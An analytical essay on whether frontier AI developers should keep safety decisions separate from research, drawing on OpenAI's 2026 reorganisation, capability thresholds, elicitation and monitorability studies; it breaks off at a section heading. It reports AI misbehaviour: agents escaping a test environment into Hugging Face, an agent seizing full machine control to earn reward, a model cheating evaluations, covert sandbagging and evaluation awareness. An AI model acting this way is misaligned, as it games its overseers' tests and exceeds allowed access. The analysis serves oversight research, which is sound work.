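# Whether AI safety decisions can be separated from AI research: knowledge of capabilities, independence and team design

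## The claim, where it comes from, and what counts as separation

Developers of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, have a research function and a safety function. Research staff design, train and improve the models. Safety staff assess the models' dangers, build safeguards, and advise or decide on whether work may proceed. People disagree about how closely the two functions should be joined. Some argue that they belong together because nobody can judge a model's safety without knowing what it can do, or direct research well without knowing its safety consequences. Others argue that the people who build a system should not also decide whether it is safe. The dispute became concrete in July 2026, when OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, put its safety teams under a research executive.

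Zeff (2026) reported the change in *OpenAI's Head of Safety Is Leaving the Company*, published by Wired on 10 July. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff in a memo that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese. Glaese, who had been vice president of research and head of alignment (the work of getting a model to do what its developers intend), became vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems since 2024, told staff the same week that he was leaving. Zeff gave no reason for his departure. Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams, replaced him on an interim basis, reporting to Glaese. *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, a critical newsletter article, states that Glaese reports to Chen. This fits their job titles, but Zeff did not state it.

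Chen gave his reasons in a memo and in a separate statement to Wired, and some press accounts confuse the two. In the memo, as Zeff quoted it, he wrote that OpenAI was "training models at a much faster cadence", that release cycles had shortened greatly, and that the company therefore faced "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". In the statement, he said that OpenAI should integrate safety work with the development of frontier models and give it "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) attributes the quotations the same way. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* attributes the words of the statement to Chen's note to employees, while Gizmodo reports that he said the memo's words to Wired. Zeff's version is the most reliable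 because he saw the memo and Wired received the statement.

The difference matters because the two reasons are separate arguments. The memo's reason is speed, since a common manager can settle more quickly who tests what and when as models come out faster. The reason Chen gave to the press is about safety staff having a say early enough to influence the work.

The July move may have changed less than the headlines suggest. Intelligibberish's *Sam Altman Hands Off AI Safety to Build Data Centers* gives a second-hand account of a report by The Information that safety already answered to Chen, after chief executive Sam Altman stepped back from overseeing it directly. If that is right, safety had come under research some months before July, and the July move put Glaese between the safety teams and Chen. Gizmodo's generous reading of the change was that a young industry keeps finding that it needs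 safety work at new points in the process. It also suggested, less generously, that the company was cutting back safety procedures to ship faster, but conceded that no direct evidence supported this.

### From training to release

A developer creates a model through a training run. Software adjusts billions of numbers inside the model, first so that it predicts text well and later through reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and a grader, often another program, rewards successful attempts. Researchers save copies along the way and test them for usefulness and for danger, such as whether the model could help someone make a weapon or break into a network. The danger tests depend on elicitation, the work of getting a model to show the most it can do, because a capability in this field means what a model can do with suitable tools, instructions and time, whether or not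 it does so in ordinary use. If the results are acceptable, employees start using the model for their own work, and eventually the company offers it to customers.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's path into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before each move to the next stage. During training, OpenAI relies on monitoring and sandboxes (sealed computing environments) because it cannot yet depend on the model's alignment. Once employees and customers have access, it relies more on alignment and on controls built around the model. OpenAI tightened many of these measures after an incident in July 2026, when its agents escaped a test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

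A safety decision is a decision whether to start, continue, restrict, delay or stop a model's training, internal use or release, based on the harm the model could do. It can be made before training begins. On 29 September, OpenAI proposed that developers prepare a safety case before any frontier reinforcement learning (RL) run. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines cover only RL training, not internal or external deployment, and OpenAI described safety cases as something it was still building towards.

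Once training is under way, test results can trigger further decisions. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for dangerous capabilities at which the company requires stronger safeguards. A model at the High threshold could amplify existing routes to severe harm and needs adequate safeguards before deployment. A model at the Critical threshold could open new routes to severe harm and also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it.

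Developers also make safety decisions while using a model internally, sometimes on evidence that no earlier test produced. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave limited internal access to a model trained for long-running tasks, saw failures that its pre-deployment tests had missed, and paused access. In one case, every command the model issued was hanging, so it ran an instruction that would have ended every process it had permission to end, but the instruction timed out. OpenAI classed such cases as low-severity and restored limited access after testing new safeguards.

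The last decision is whether to release the model, and OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra at this stage. Other developers' written policies set out similar stages. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists commitments to test models during training, before deployment and after deployment, along with conditions for halting development.

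A safety team that first sees the model in the week before launch has therefore missed most of the decisions relevant to its work. Chen's remark about an earlier role is right on this point. But making safety decisions earlier also shifts the conflict of interest to the researchers, because stopping a training run interrupts their own work, while delaying a launch mainly hurts the people who sell the product.

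### The argument in steps

Neither of Chen's texts lays out a full case for integration, which here means placing the research and safety functions under one leader, in the same teams, or both. Reconstructed, the case runs:

1. Good safety decisions need knowledge of capabilities.
2. Good research decisions need knowledge of safety consequences.
3. Therefore a developer should not separate the safety function from the research function.

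OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September 2026, gives an example of premise 1. After further testing, OpenAI concluded there that its model Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. This meant that, with the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. This finding brought the stronger safeguards into force, and without it nobody would have known which rule applied.

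An example for premise 2 is the choice of whether to let the automated grader in RL training see a model's reasoning, which looks like ordinary research engineering. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and people or programs monitor that text for signs of misbehaviour. If the grader can also see it, the model may learn to write reasoning that pleases the grader, making the text an unreliable guide to what the model is doing. OpenAI's September guidelines, as The Indian Express summarised them, therefore advise hiding the reasoning from graders. A researcher who did not know about this effect could damage the monitoring without noticing.

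So both premises are plausible, but they are only about what people know. They don't establish the conclusion, which is about who works for whom and, in practice, who can say no. An auditor also needs to know a company's accounts in detail, but that doesn't mean the finance director should sign the audit.

The argument is incomplete without two further claims. The first is that safety staff don't learn enough of what researchers know unless both groups report to the same managers. The second is that the knowledge gained by sharing managers is worth more than the independence lost. Either claim could be true in general, but more likely each is true for some decisions and false for others. Departments can easily share test scores and log files, for example, but may find it harder to share the skill of getting a new model to perform at its best.

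Someone can also accept both premises and place the authority elsewhere. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, comes close to this in remarks quoted in Business Today's *‘No one is prepared for the consequences’*. He wrote that it is becoming harder to understand exactly how capable AI is, which bears on premise 1, and that "scaling AI systems has to be constrained by our confidence in safety", which is close to premise 2. He then called for safety standards that independent auditors, governments or international bodies could eventually enforce.

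The argument also persuades more than it should because the word "safety" covers two jobs, making a model safer and judging whether it is safe enough. Heidecke's department did both. The Next Web lists its work as model alignment, rule-based reward systems (written rules that help to score a model's answers during training) and evaluations for dangerous capabilities. The first two happen inside training, and it is hard to see how a team could do them well from a distance. That reasoning does not apply as clearly to evaluations that inform a decision on whether to proceed. When one department holds both jobs, a good case for integrating the first is easily mistaken for a case for integrating the second.

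### Four things a developer can join or separate

The word "separation" is just as loose. It can refer to any of four arrangements, each of which a developer can change independently.

**Knowledge and access** concerns what safety staff have access to: unreleased models, training data, logs and the researchers themselves. OpenAI gave outside evaluators this kind of access but kept everything else separate when it began a pilot with embedded assessors, who work inside a developer. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, staff of Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring in a secure on-site environment. The assessors still answer to their own employers while working at OpenAI.

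**The reporting line** is the chain of managers who set a person's tasks, pay and promotion. This is what OpenAI altered in July, when Jain began reporting to Glaese. (By August a spokesperson was calling Jain "our head of safety" while denying a report that the company had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, as told in The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026).)

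**Decision rights** are the recognised authority to approve, delay or veto a step. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the result. Zeff's account of the July memo describes no change to this arrangement. The September guidelines would distribute authority differently. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, several senior people would each hold a veto over a training run, including a research head or vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. A head of safety who holds such a veto and reports to a research executive has separate decision rights but is still in the research reporting line.

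**Resources and careers** covers who allocates computing power and staff, and what gets people promoted. The same guidelines propose holding research leaders accountable for safety cases and incident response in their performance reviews. This would tie their career prospects to safety without moving anyone to a different team.

Once these are distinguished, a team can be integrated in some respects and independent in others. Premises 1 and 2 strongly support integrating knowledge and access. They lend some support to changing researchers' incentives, since people look for the safety consequences of their work more readily when their careers depend on doing so. They imply nothing about decision rights, and they support a shared reporting line only if the two further claims hold.

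### The case for separation of duties

Separation of duties is the rule that whoever does a piece of work does not also approve it. The case for it holds even if researchers are careful and honest. A research leader has spent months and a great deal of computing power on a model, and has probably promised a date. The evidence on danger is often ambiguous, since a model that fails a test may lack the capability, or the testers may have elicited it badly. Somebody who wants to proceed will tend, in good faith, to accept the first explanation. An assessor with no stake in the launch also makes mistakes, but has less reason to make them all in the same direction. More knowledge does not remove this bias, because the people who know the model best are usually the most invested in it. Someone who favors separation can therefore accept both premises and still reject the conclusion.

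Reporting lines also affect who learns about disagreements. If safety and research report to the same executive, that executive can settle a dispute between them without anyone more senior finding out. If they report separately, whoever wants to override the safety assessors has to do so in front of someone more senior, who then shares the responsibility. The Next Web reports that critics of the July change made a shorter version of this argument, saying that a safety team inside research has less independence and less leverage to delay or block a product.

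*The Safety Function Gets a New Boss* goes further and argues that the change moved safety "further from the decisions that govern the release cadence". Chen had promised safety a more direct role. Both could be right, because safety staff may now hear about a launch months earlier but have less power to delay it.

The rule also requires less distance than the word "separation" suggests. The builder may not give the approval, but an assessor may still attend the training team's meetings, read its logs or borrow its best engineers for a week of testing, as long as someone outside the research line decides whether the model goes ahead and makes the decisions about the assessor's career.

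## Why a safety decision depends on knowing what the model can do

How much an assessor needs from the training team depends on what goes into a safety decision. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework amounts to five steps: the company describes a threat, sets a capability threshold, tests the model and matches safeguards to the result, and then someone makes the decision. OpenAI applied the criteria in the framework's second version, dated 15 April 2025, to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

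### From a threat to a decision

OpenAI tracks a dangerous capability under the framework only if it meets five criteria. The capability must be measurable and have a plausible path to causing harm. The harm must be severe, meaning thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It must also be harm that nobody could have caused with the tools of 2021, and it must be immediate or impossible to undo. The three areas that qualify are biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (a model's ability to speed up AI research, including work on itself).

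Specialists can do most of this without having seen the model. A microbiologist knows at which stage most amateurs fail when they try to make a pathogen, and that doesn't change when a developer trains a new model.

The thresholds turn each threat into a description of what a model would have to be able to do.

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with only basic training meaningful help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process of making a biological threat unaided |
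| Cybersecurity | Automates whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems unaided, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a high-level goal |
| AI self-improvement | Has the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Automates AI research fully, or produces a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

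These descriptions determine what counts as evidence. The High level in biology depends on what novices can do with a model's help, so a quiz given to the model alone is only indirect evidence. The Critical level in cybersecurity involves flaws that nobody has found yet, so a test built from published flaws can't show whether a model has reached it.

OpenAI uses two kinds of test to assess whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. Automated evaluations have "indicative thresholds", which are scores the company fixes in advance as signs that a model may have crossed one. Slower "deep dives" check these results with expert attackers, laboratory studies or outside evaluators. The tests should approximate what a determined attacker could get out of the model, so testers use the strongest settings, a version that almost never refuses, and the best available harness (the software that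 gives a model its tools and controls what it remembers). If OpenAI plans to publish the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), testers may also retrain it, because an attacker could. The final judgement depends on all the evidence, not on a score alone. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, points out that the framework gives no details of the capability tests, so an outside reader cannot tell what result would count as crossing a threshold.

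A High rating in biology or cybersecurity requires protection against misuse before outside release. In cybersecurity it also requires protection against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use. Under the framework, a Critical rating requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. In 2025 the company expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical threshold. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the rewriting had started when Astra was already close to that threshold.

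Some safeguards are claims about a model's capabilities. For example, OpenAI's staff may argue that a misaligned model won't cause severe harm because it cannot carry out long tasks on its own. This safeguard provides no protection if the tests behind that claim underestimate what the model can do.

The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision. The company's leadership appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group and can decide without it, while the board can reverse the decision. Few of these people will have run a test themselves, so they depend on what the testers report. A wrong estimate early in the process leads to the wrong safeguards and a badly informed decision, even if everyone afterwards does their job well.

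### How the estimate goes wrong

The most common fault is weak elicitation. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules and goals the player must work out without instructions. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reports two sets of scores for the same model, published on the same day. The Standard harness is the same for every developer's models and lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. Astra's best score with it was 62.7%. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models, which preserve the model's private reasoning between moves and condense long histories into summaries. Astra scored 99.9% with that harness.

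Those two figures come from different reasoning settings, but the gap remains when the settings match. At the maximum setting, Astra scored 62.7% in the first harness and 98.6% in the second. At the low setting, it scored 17.5% and 98.0%. With reasoning set to "none", it still reached 96.7% in the second harness, well above its best result in the first. The higher of the two headline scores also cost less to produce, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

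According to ARC Prize, one harness shows how models compare under equal conditions, and the other shows what a model can do with its maker's tools. The second matters more for a safety decision, because an attacker has no reason to choose a neutral set-up. Puzzle games aren't dangerous, but the case shows how large a measurement error can be even when the model itself hasn't changed.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had measured the same effect five weeks earlier on an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The model's low score had puzzled OpenAI's staff because it had solved open problems in mathematics. They read its attempts and found that the harness discarded its private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters.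 When the staff kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of deleting old moves, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48%.

The company was testing its own product and had an obvious interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's later result with Astra supports its finding. The effect also appears outside puzzles. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) cites 2024 work by METR in which differences in elicitation changed the results much more than differences between model versions did, on certain tasks that require models to take actions.

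A score reported without its set-up can also mislead in the opposite direction. Many outlets compared Astra's 99.9% with a score of 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although the two came from different harnesses. The Next Web corrected the comparison in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* and admitted that it had printed it too. An executive who receives only a number from the testers could make the same mistake.

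**Tests that have reached their ceiling** fail in another way. ExploitBench measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, and Astra scored 100%. A perfect score shows that the model can handle the hardest question on the test, but not how much more it can do. The score might also have been inflated, because the model might have seen the published flaws in its training data. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then directed it at a well-defended browser and operating system, where it again found new flaws and built working attacks on them. Only this later evidence was directly relevant to the Critical threshold, because ExploitBench tests known flaws.

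When a model scores near the maximum on a test, the test can't measure how much more the model can do. Correcting this takes knowledge from research staff about what went into the training data, and from security specialists about what a harder and more relevant test would look like. The security specialists may work at any organization.

Cheating made GPT-5.6 Sol almost impossible to measure. METR usually measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test uses more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. METR (2026) counts exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids as cheating. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR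 had tested with the same harness. In one task it used code hidden in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

| How METR scored the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
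| As success | Over 270 hours | None given; beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The usual rule put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from earlier in the year. Under the most generous rule, it could do nearly seven weeks of full-time human work. METR does not consider any of these figures robust.

The right way to score a cheat depends on the threat. If the worry is that a model could replace a research engineer, a stolen answer shouldn't count as finished work, although scoring it as a failure will understate the ability of a model that could have done the task honestly. If the worry is hacking, breaking into the hidden tests is some evidence of the dangerous skill, and scoring it as a failure discards that evidence. METR instead relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared with it to conclude that GPT-5.6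 Sol did not reach the Critical level for self-improvement.

**A model may also recognise that it is being tested**, which testers call evaluation awareness. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) separates two related behaviours. In metagaming, the model reasons about how someone will grade, reward or monitor it. In oversight gaming, it also acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the test's validity. Forkast, a second-hand source, reports that the evaluator Apollo Research found signs of evaluation awareness in 41.1% of Astra's samples at high reasoning effort.

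A model that recognises a test will score lower on capability only if it also holds back on purpose, which is called sandbagging. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when the company's testers pushed Astra to sandbag, it could do so without the company's monitors noticing. The testers had mostly instructed the model to evade the monitors, so the finding shows that Astra can hide sandbagging but is poor evidence that it tends to. Under the framework, testers who can't overcome sandbagging should assume a cautious upper bound on what the model could do.

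Evaluation awareness is a bigger problem for tests of behaviour. In a trap modelled on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into the surrounding systems in 56% of trials and Astra in none. If Astra can tell a trap from real work, its result is weaker evidence of how it would behave in real work. Six days after publishing the system card, OpenAI added a caution that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings. Someone who can read the model's unedited reasoning, and not only the scores, can at least look for places where it mentions a trap.

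### What a shortfall does to the decision

A made-up example shows why elicitation matters so much near a threshold. Suppose that dangerous capability runs along a single scale, the threshold is 10, and a new model's true capability is 12. The model therefore needs the stronger safeguards. The test has a random error that follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2. Weak elicitation also lowers the score by a fixed amount, the shortfall *s*. The developer treats the model as safe if it scores below 10, and the probability of that mistake is

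P(score below 10) = Φ((10 − (12 − *s*)) / 2) = Φ((*s* − 2) / 2)

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *x*. The last column below gives the same probability when the developer averages four independent tests, which cuts the standard deviation from 2 to 1.

| Shortfall | Average score | Passes as safe, one test | Passes as safe, average of four |
|---|---|---|---|
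| 0 | 12 | 16% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 11.5 | 23% | 7% |
| 3 | 9 | 69% | 84% |

Testers miss the dangerous model about one time in four with good elicitation and more than two times in three with poor elicitation. Extra testing helps a team that knows how to get the best from the model. It harms a team that doesn't, because averaging removes random error without correcting the underestimate of what the model can do, so the team becomes more certain of the wrong answer.

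A team that knew its shortfall was 3 could correct for it by acting on any score above 7, and would then miss the dangerous model only 16% of the time. But nobody observes the shortfall directly. If a team adopted the lower cut-off out of caution when its real shortfall was only 0.5, it would flag a harmless model with a true capability of 8 about 60% of the time, compared with 11% at the original cut-off. Besides producing a better score, research staff can judge how good the elicitation was, so that the assessor knows how large a margin to add. The framework sensibly treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do, but an assessor can't tell from a lower bound how much higher the true capability might be.

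Real capabilities don't lie on one scale, and test errors may be lopsided. The percentages would change with other assumptions, but errors in one direction would still not average out.

### Decisions that need little knowledge of the model

The example concerns a model close to a threshold. Many safety decisions don't depend on such a fine judgement, and premise 1 of the argument for integration is too broad because it includes them.

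A security engineer can enforce basic security rules without knowing any test results. The framework calls for strict limits on access to all models, whatever their test scores. In November 2026 OpenAI also said that developers should train frontier models with no live internet access. Checking that the barriers hold is harder. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to escape its training environment, because a barrier that stops one model may not stop a more capable one.

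Whether a legal duty applies often depends on something simpler than capability. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets laws such as the EU AI Act, depends on legal thresholds for compute, the amount of calculation that went into a model. Anyone with the training records can work that out. But compute is only a proxy for danger, and OpenAI observed in 2025 that advances in reasoning sometimes let it improve a model without a major new training run. Once the duties apply, capability matters too, because the framework covers the assessment of risks such as cyberattacks.

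Precautionary rules still require some knowledge of what a model can do, but less of it. On 7 August 2026, more than three weeks before it classified Astra as Critical, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule that level out, and it strengthened its controls on that basis. An assessor with limited access could often conclude that a capability cannot be ruled out, which is much easier than establishing that the model has it. But OpenAI had evidence from several days of internal tests and from expert assessments. Without any evidence, an assessor would have to reach the same conclusion about every new model.

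A developer that doesn't know what its models can do could apply its strictest safeguards to all of them. It would then rarely miss a dangerous model, but it would use protections that many models don't need. Constantin puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. A company may accept that overhead for one exceptional model but resist it for a whole product line. Precaution can therefore replace knowledge of capabilities, but the less the assessor knows, the greater the overhead.

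Knowing what a model can do also matters less once it has clearly crossed the threshold for dangerous capability. The remaining questions are whether the safeguards work and how the model behaves when it could do harm. METR focused on capability when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol because it thought that, for current models, limited capability was a more important barrier to catastrophic loss of control than alignment. It expects alignment to matter more as capabilities grow.

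### Whether people outside research can know enough

Premise 1 holds for decisions near a threshold, because an assessor who doesn't know how to elicit a model's abilities will often get the answer wrong. It is less clear that the assessor has to be part of the research organization.

The ARC-AGI-3 episode suggests otherwise. OpenAI published the two settings on 29 July, and when Astra launched in early September, ARC Prize ran the model itself in a harness that had both. An independent organisation was therefore using the developer's knowledge within about five weeks, without any change in who reported to whom. Outsiders may sometimes manage without such help. Strands Agents, which makes open-source software for running models, claims that its harness raised the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 on the same benchmark from 30.16% to 99.95%, though this claim about its own product is unverified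 and deserves less weight than ARC Prize's results.

People who work inside a developer can also misjudge what a model can do. OpenAI has admitted that before ARC-AGI-3, its staff had also been surprised by a low score on at least one other public benchmark that turned out to be caused by discarded reasoning. In September it corrected Astra's published results on HealthBench, another of its evaluations, because someone had misconfigured the test.

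METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much an outside evaluator can learn when given access. OpenAI supplied the finished model, a "railfree" version, the model's raw reasoning, a guide to setting up its coding harness and answers to a questionnaire about risk. With these, METR found the cheating and concluded that it shouldn't trust its own headline figure. To get a reliable measurement, it needed a set of long tasks on which the model couldn't cheat, and working in OpenAI's research department would not have provided one. METR does say that an ordinary evaluation before release can't determine whether continued training is teaching models to evade the monitors. Finding out would take deep access to a developer's internal systems, but that access could go to someone who doesn't report to research.

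Some of the relevant knowledge doesn't exist before a model's release. OpenAI argues in *How we think about safety and alignment* that developers learn how to make the next system safe by watching people use the current one. Users and attackers keep inventing better ways to work with a model, so its makers can't give an assessor a final list of what it can do.

The ability to diagnose a strange result is probably the hardest thing to hand over to a separate safety team. Any programmer could switch on the two settings that fixed GPT-5.6 Sol's low score, but finding them was harder. OpenAI's staff started from ARC Prize's published analysis of an earlier model, then compared the failed attempts with what they knew about how the company trains and runs its models. An outside tester might have seen the same failed attempts and concluded that the model was bad at puzzles. A separate safety team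 therefore needs to consult researchers when a result looks wrong, as well as read their documentation.

A safety decision also depends on the research team wanting to help. OpenAI's staff investigated the ARC-AGI-3 score because it made a flagship model look weak. A low score on a test of whether a model can help with biological weapons would be good news for anyone hoping to launch, so the research team would have much less reason to check whether the harness was at fault.

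## Why research decisions need knowledge of safety, and whether safety research needs frontier models

Research staff also make decisions that affect safety, often long before anyone calls them safety decisions. They choose which behavior training rewards, what the graders can read, which network design to use and where to run the model. A release review comes months later, when mistakes are much harder to correct. OpenAI, for example, had already trained GPT-6.1 Astra when it shelved the model. Premise 2 of the argument for integration holds that making research decisions like these well requires knowledge of their safety consequences.

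### What training rewards

Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earned a reward, including methods the task's author never intended. Researchers call this reward hacking. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent (a model that works with tools over many steps) that had to recreate a software package without seeing the original. It exploited a flaw in the testing interface, copied the original into its answer and received a high reward. According to OpenAI's longer technical report on the incident, another agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the page offered no way to set one. The agent gave itself full control of the machine, changed the time and earned its reward.

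The second task was broken, and broken tasks can train a model to cheat as well as waste computing power. Suppose a pass earns 1 point and a failure earns 0, and that on a sound task honest work passes 60% of the time and cheating 20%. Honest work earns more on average, so training favours it. On an impossible task, honest work always fails but cheating still passes 20% of the time, so training with the same grader favours cheating.

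A researcher can discourage cheating with a penalty. If the grader catches half of all attempts and deducts a point each time, cheating earns −0.3 on average. The researcher can also reward the agent for reporting that a task can't be done. But if giving up always earns 0.3, the agent will also abandon hard tasks that it could have solved one time in five. Setting these rewards well requires knowing which tasks are impossible and how often the grader misses a cheat.

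OpenAI tries to repair faulty tasks, but says that unstable infrastructure and the scale of its training make it hard to ensure that an agent can solve every problem as intended. After the Hugging Face incident, its staff reviewed the written reasoning from a training run that had contributed to the model mainly responsible. They found that agents had probed systems outside their tasks more and more often as the run went on. The evidence was in the logs, but nobody looked for it until after the model had learned the habit. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of that model and of others derived from it.

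### Whether graders can read the reasoning

OpenAI had seen in earlier work why graders shouldn't read a model's reasoning. Its models often stated plans to cheat outright ("Let's hack"), but when trainers strongly supervised that text, a model could learn to hide its intent and keep misbehaving.

Developers knew this and still exposed the reasoning by accident. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines the mistake at OpenAI, where graders in some training runs for recent models could read the model's written reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT). OpenAI found the problem after building a tool that scans training runs for it. Anthropic had made the same mistake in 8% of RL episodes for Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Ignorance among OpenAI's leaders doesn't explain the error there. Mark Chen, one of those leaders, had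 co-written *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), which called on developers to consider how their development choices affect monitorability, meaning how reliably a model's reasoning and actions reveal misbehaviour.

To find out whether the exposure had done harm, OpenAI needed a measure. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from the company's researchers, uses a score called g-mean²:

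g-mean² = (share of misbehaviour that the monitor flags) × (share of harmless cases that it clears)

A monitor that flags 90% of misbehaviour and clears 80% of harmless cases has a monitorability score of 0.72. One that flags everything scores 0, because it clears no harmless cases. OpenAI found that the monitorability score stayed fairly constant through the affected training, and it could not detect any effect of the reasoning on the graders' scores. It also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found the monitorability score unaffected, but it did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

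Redwood Research considered this moderately strong evidence and said it removed about 80% of the extra concern that the mistake had raised. The remaining concern is about rare events, which an average score can miss. The affected grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's attempts. If the model mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of those, that would be 15 attempts in every million. If it lost reward each time, it might learn to stop mentioning the wish while its g-mean² hardly moved. OpenAI's experiments had not substantially changed the features of reasoning that they measured, although in all but one case they had put more samples under this kind of pressure than the training of any released model had. Redwood replied that rare admissions might be more sensitive than those features. It put the chance that the models had learned to suppress such admissions at roughly 3%.

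A developer that finds this mistake late can't recover the missing evidence from the finished model. It can repeat the training, which is expensive, or accept some doubt about what the model would have written without the mistake. Redwood also noted that OpenAI sometimes trains new models on the outputs of older ones, so a fault may pass to the next model. But Redwood warned against concentrating on this one error, because rewarding only a model's outputs can also change how it reasons.

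### Architecture and the choices around it

Some design choices affect how easily a model can be monitored even if nobody grades its reasoning. A looped language model runs the same layers several times before producing each word, so it can do more computation without writing more. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) compares four passes with eight in two models from the Ouro family, on eight tasks under two stress tests. Across the 32 comparisons, changes in monitorability were not significantly related to changes in the length of the written reasoning (rank correlations of 0.25 and 0.17) or to how often the models' answers passed verification. A researcher who confirmed that a model with more passes still solved its tasks and wrote about as much as before would therefore have learned little about whether it had become harder to monitor.

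A developer can also monitor a model's activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it runs. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) reports how well such monitors catch a model's confident errors. Two small open models from the Pythia family, one with 1 billion parameters (16 layers) and one with 1.4 billion (24 layers), both developed an internal signal of how good their decisions were. Further training preserved the signal in the smaller model but erased it in the larger one, even as the larger one got better at predicting text. A developer who compared the two only on capability would have chosen the one that was harder to monitor. A developer who discovers such a loss only after training may have to choose between a weaker monitor and another training run.

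Loss of monitorability in written reasoning may be easier to repair. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, worked with three "model organisms", models that researchers use to study a particular fault. Compressing the reasoning, training against a monitor and training on certain synthetic documents can all weaken the link between what a model writes and what it does. The researchers added a training stage that strengthens this link by maximising the mutual information between the reasoning *C* and the output *Y*:

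I(*C*; *Y*) = H(*Y*) − H(*Y* | *C*)

H(*Y*) is the uncertainty about the output before anyone reads the reasoning, and H(*Y* | *C*) is what remains afterwards. If a model is equally likely to take either of two actions, the uncertainty is one bit. The reasoning carries one bit of information about the choice if it always reveals it, and none if it reads the same either way. The extra stage recovered most or all of the lost monitorability in the three models. It also helped monitors predict unsafe behaviour in models without the fault. The formula doesn't guarantee that a person could read the reasoning, since a private code can also carry plenty of information. A developer would therefore still need to test the result with real monitors. The developer would also have to know that something was wrong with a model, or apply the extra stage to every model.

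Ordinary decisions about cost can also affect oversight. *Monitoring Monitorability* reports that longer reasoning is usually easier to monitor. A separate OpenAI study found that larger models were somewhat better at controlling what they write in their reasoning, and that this ability fell as models reasoned for longer. Less control helps oversight because it makes it harder for a model to disguise its reasoning. An engineer who shortens the reasoning to save money may therefore unintentionally make the model harder to oversee.

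### The Hugging Face incident

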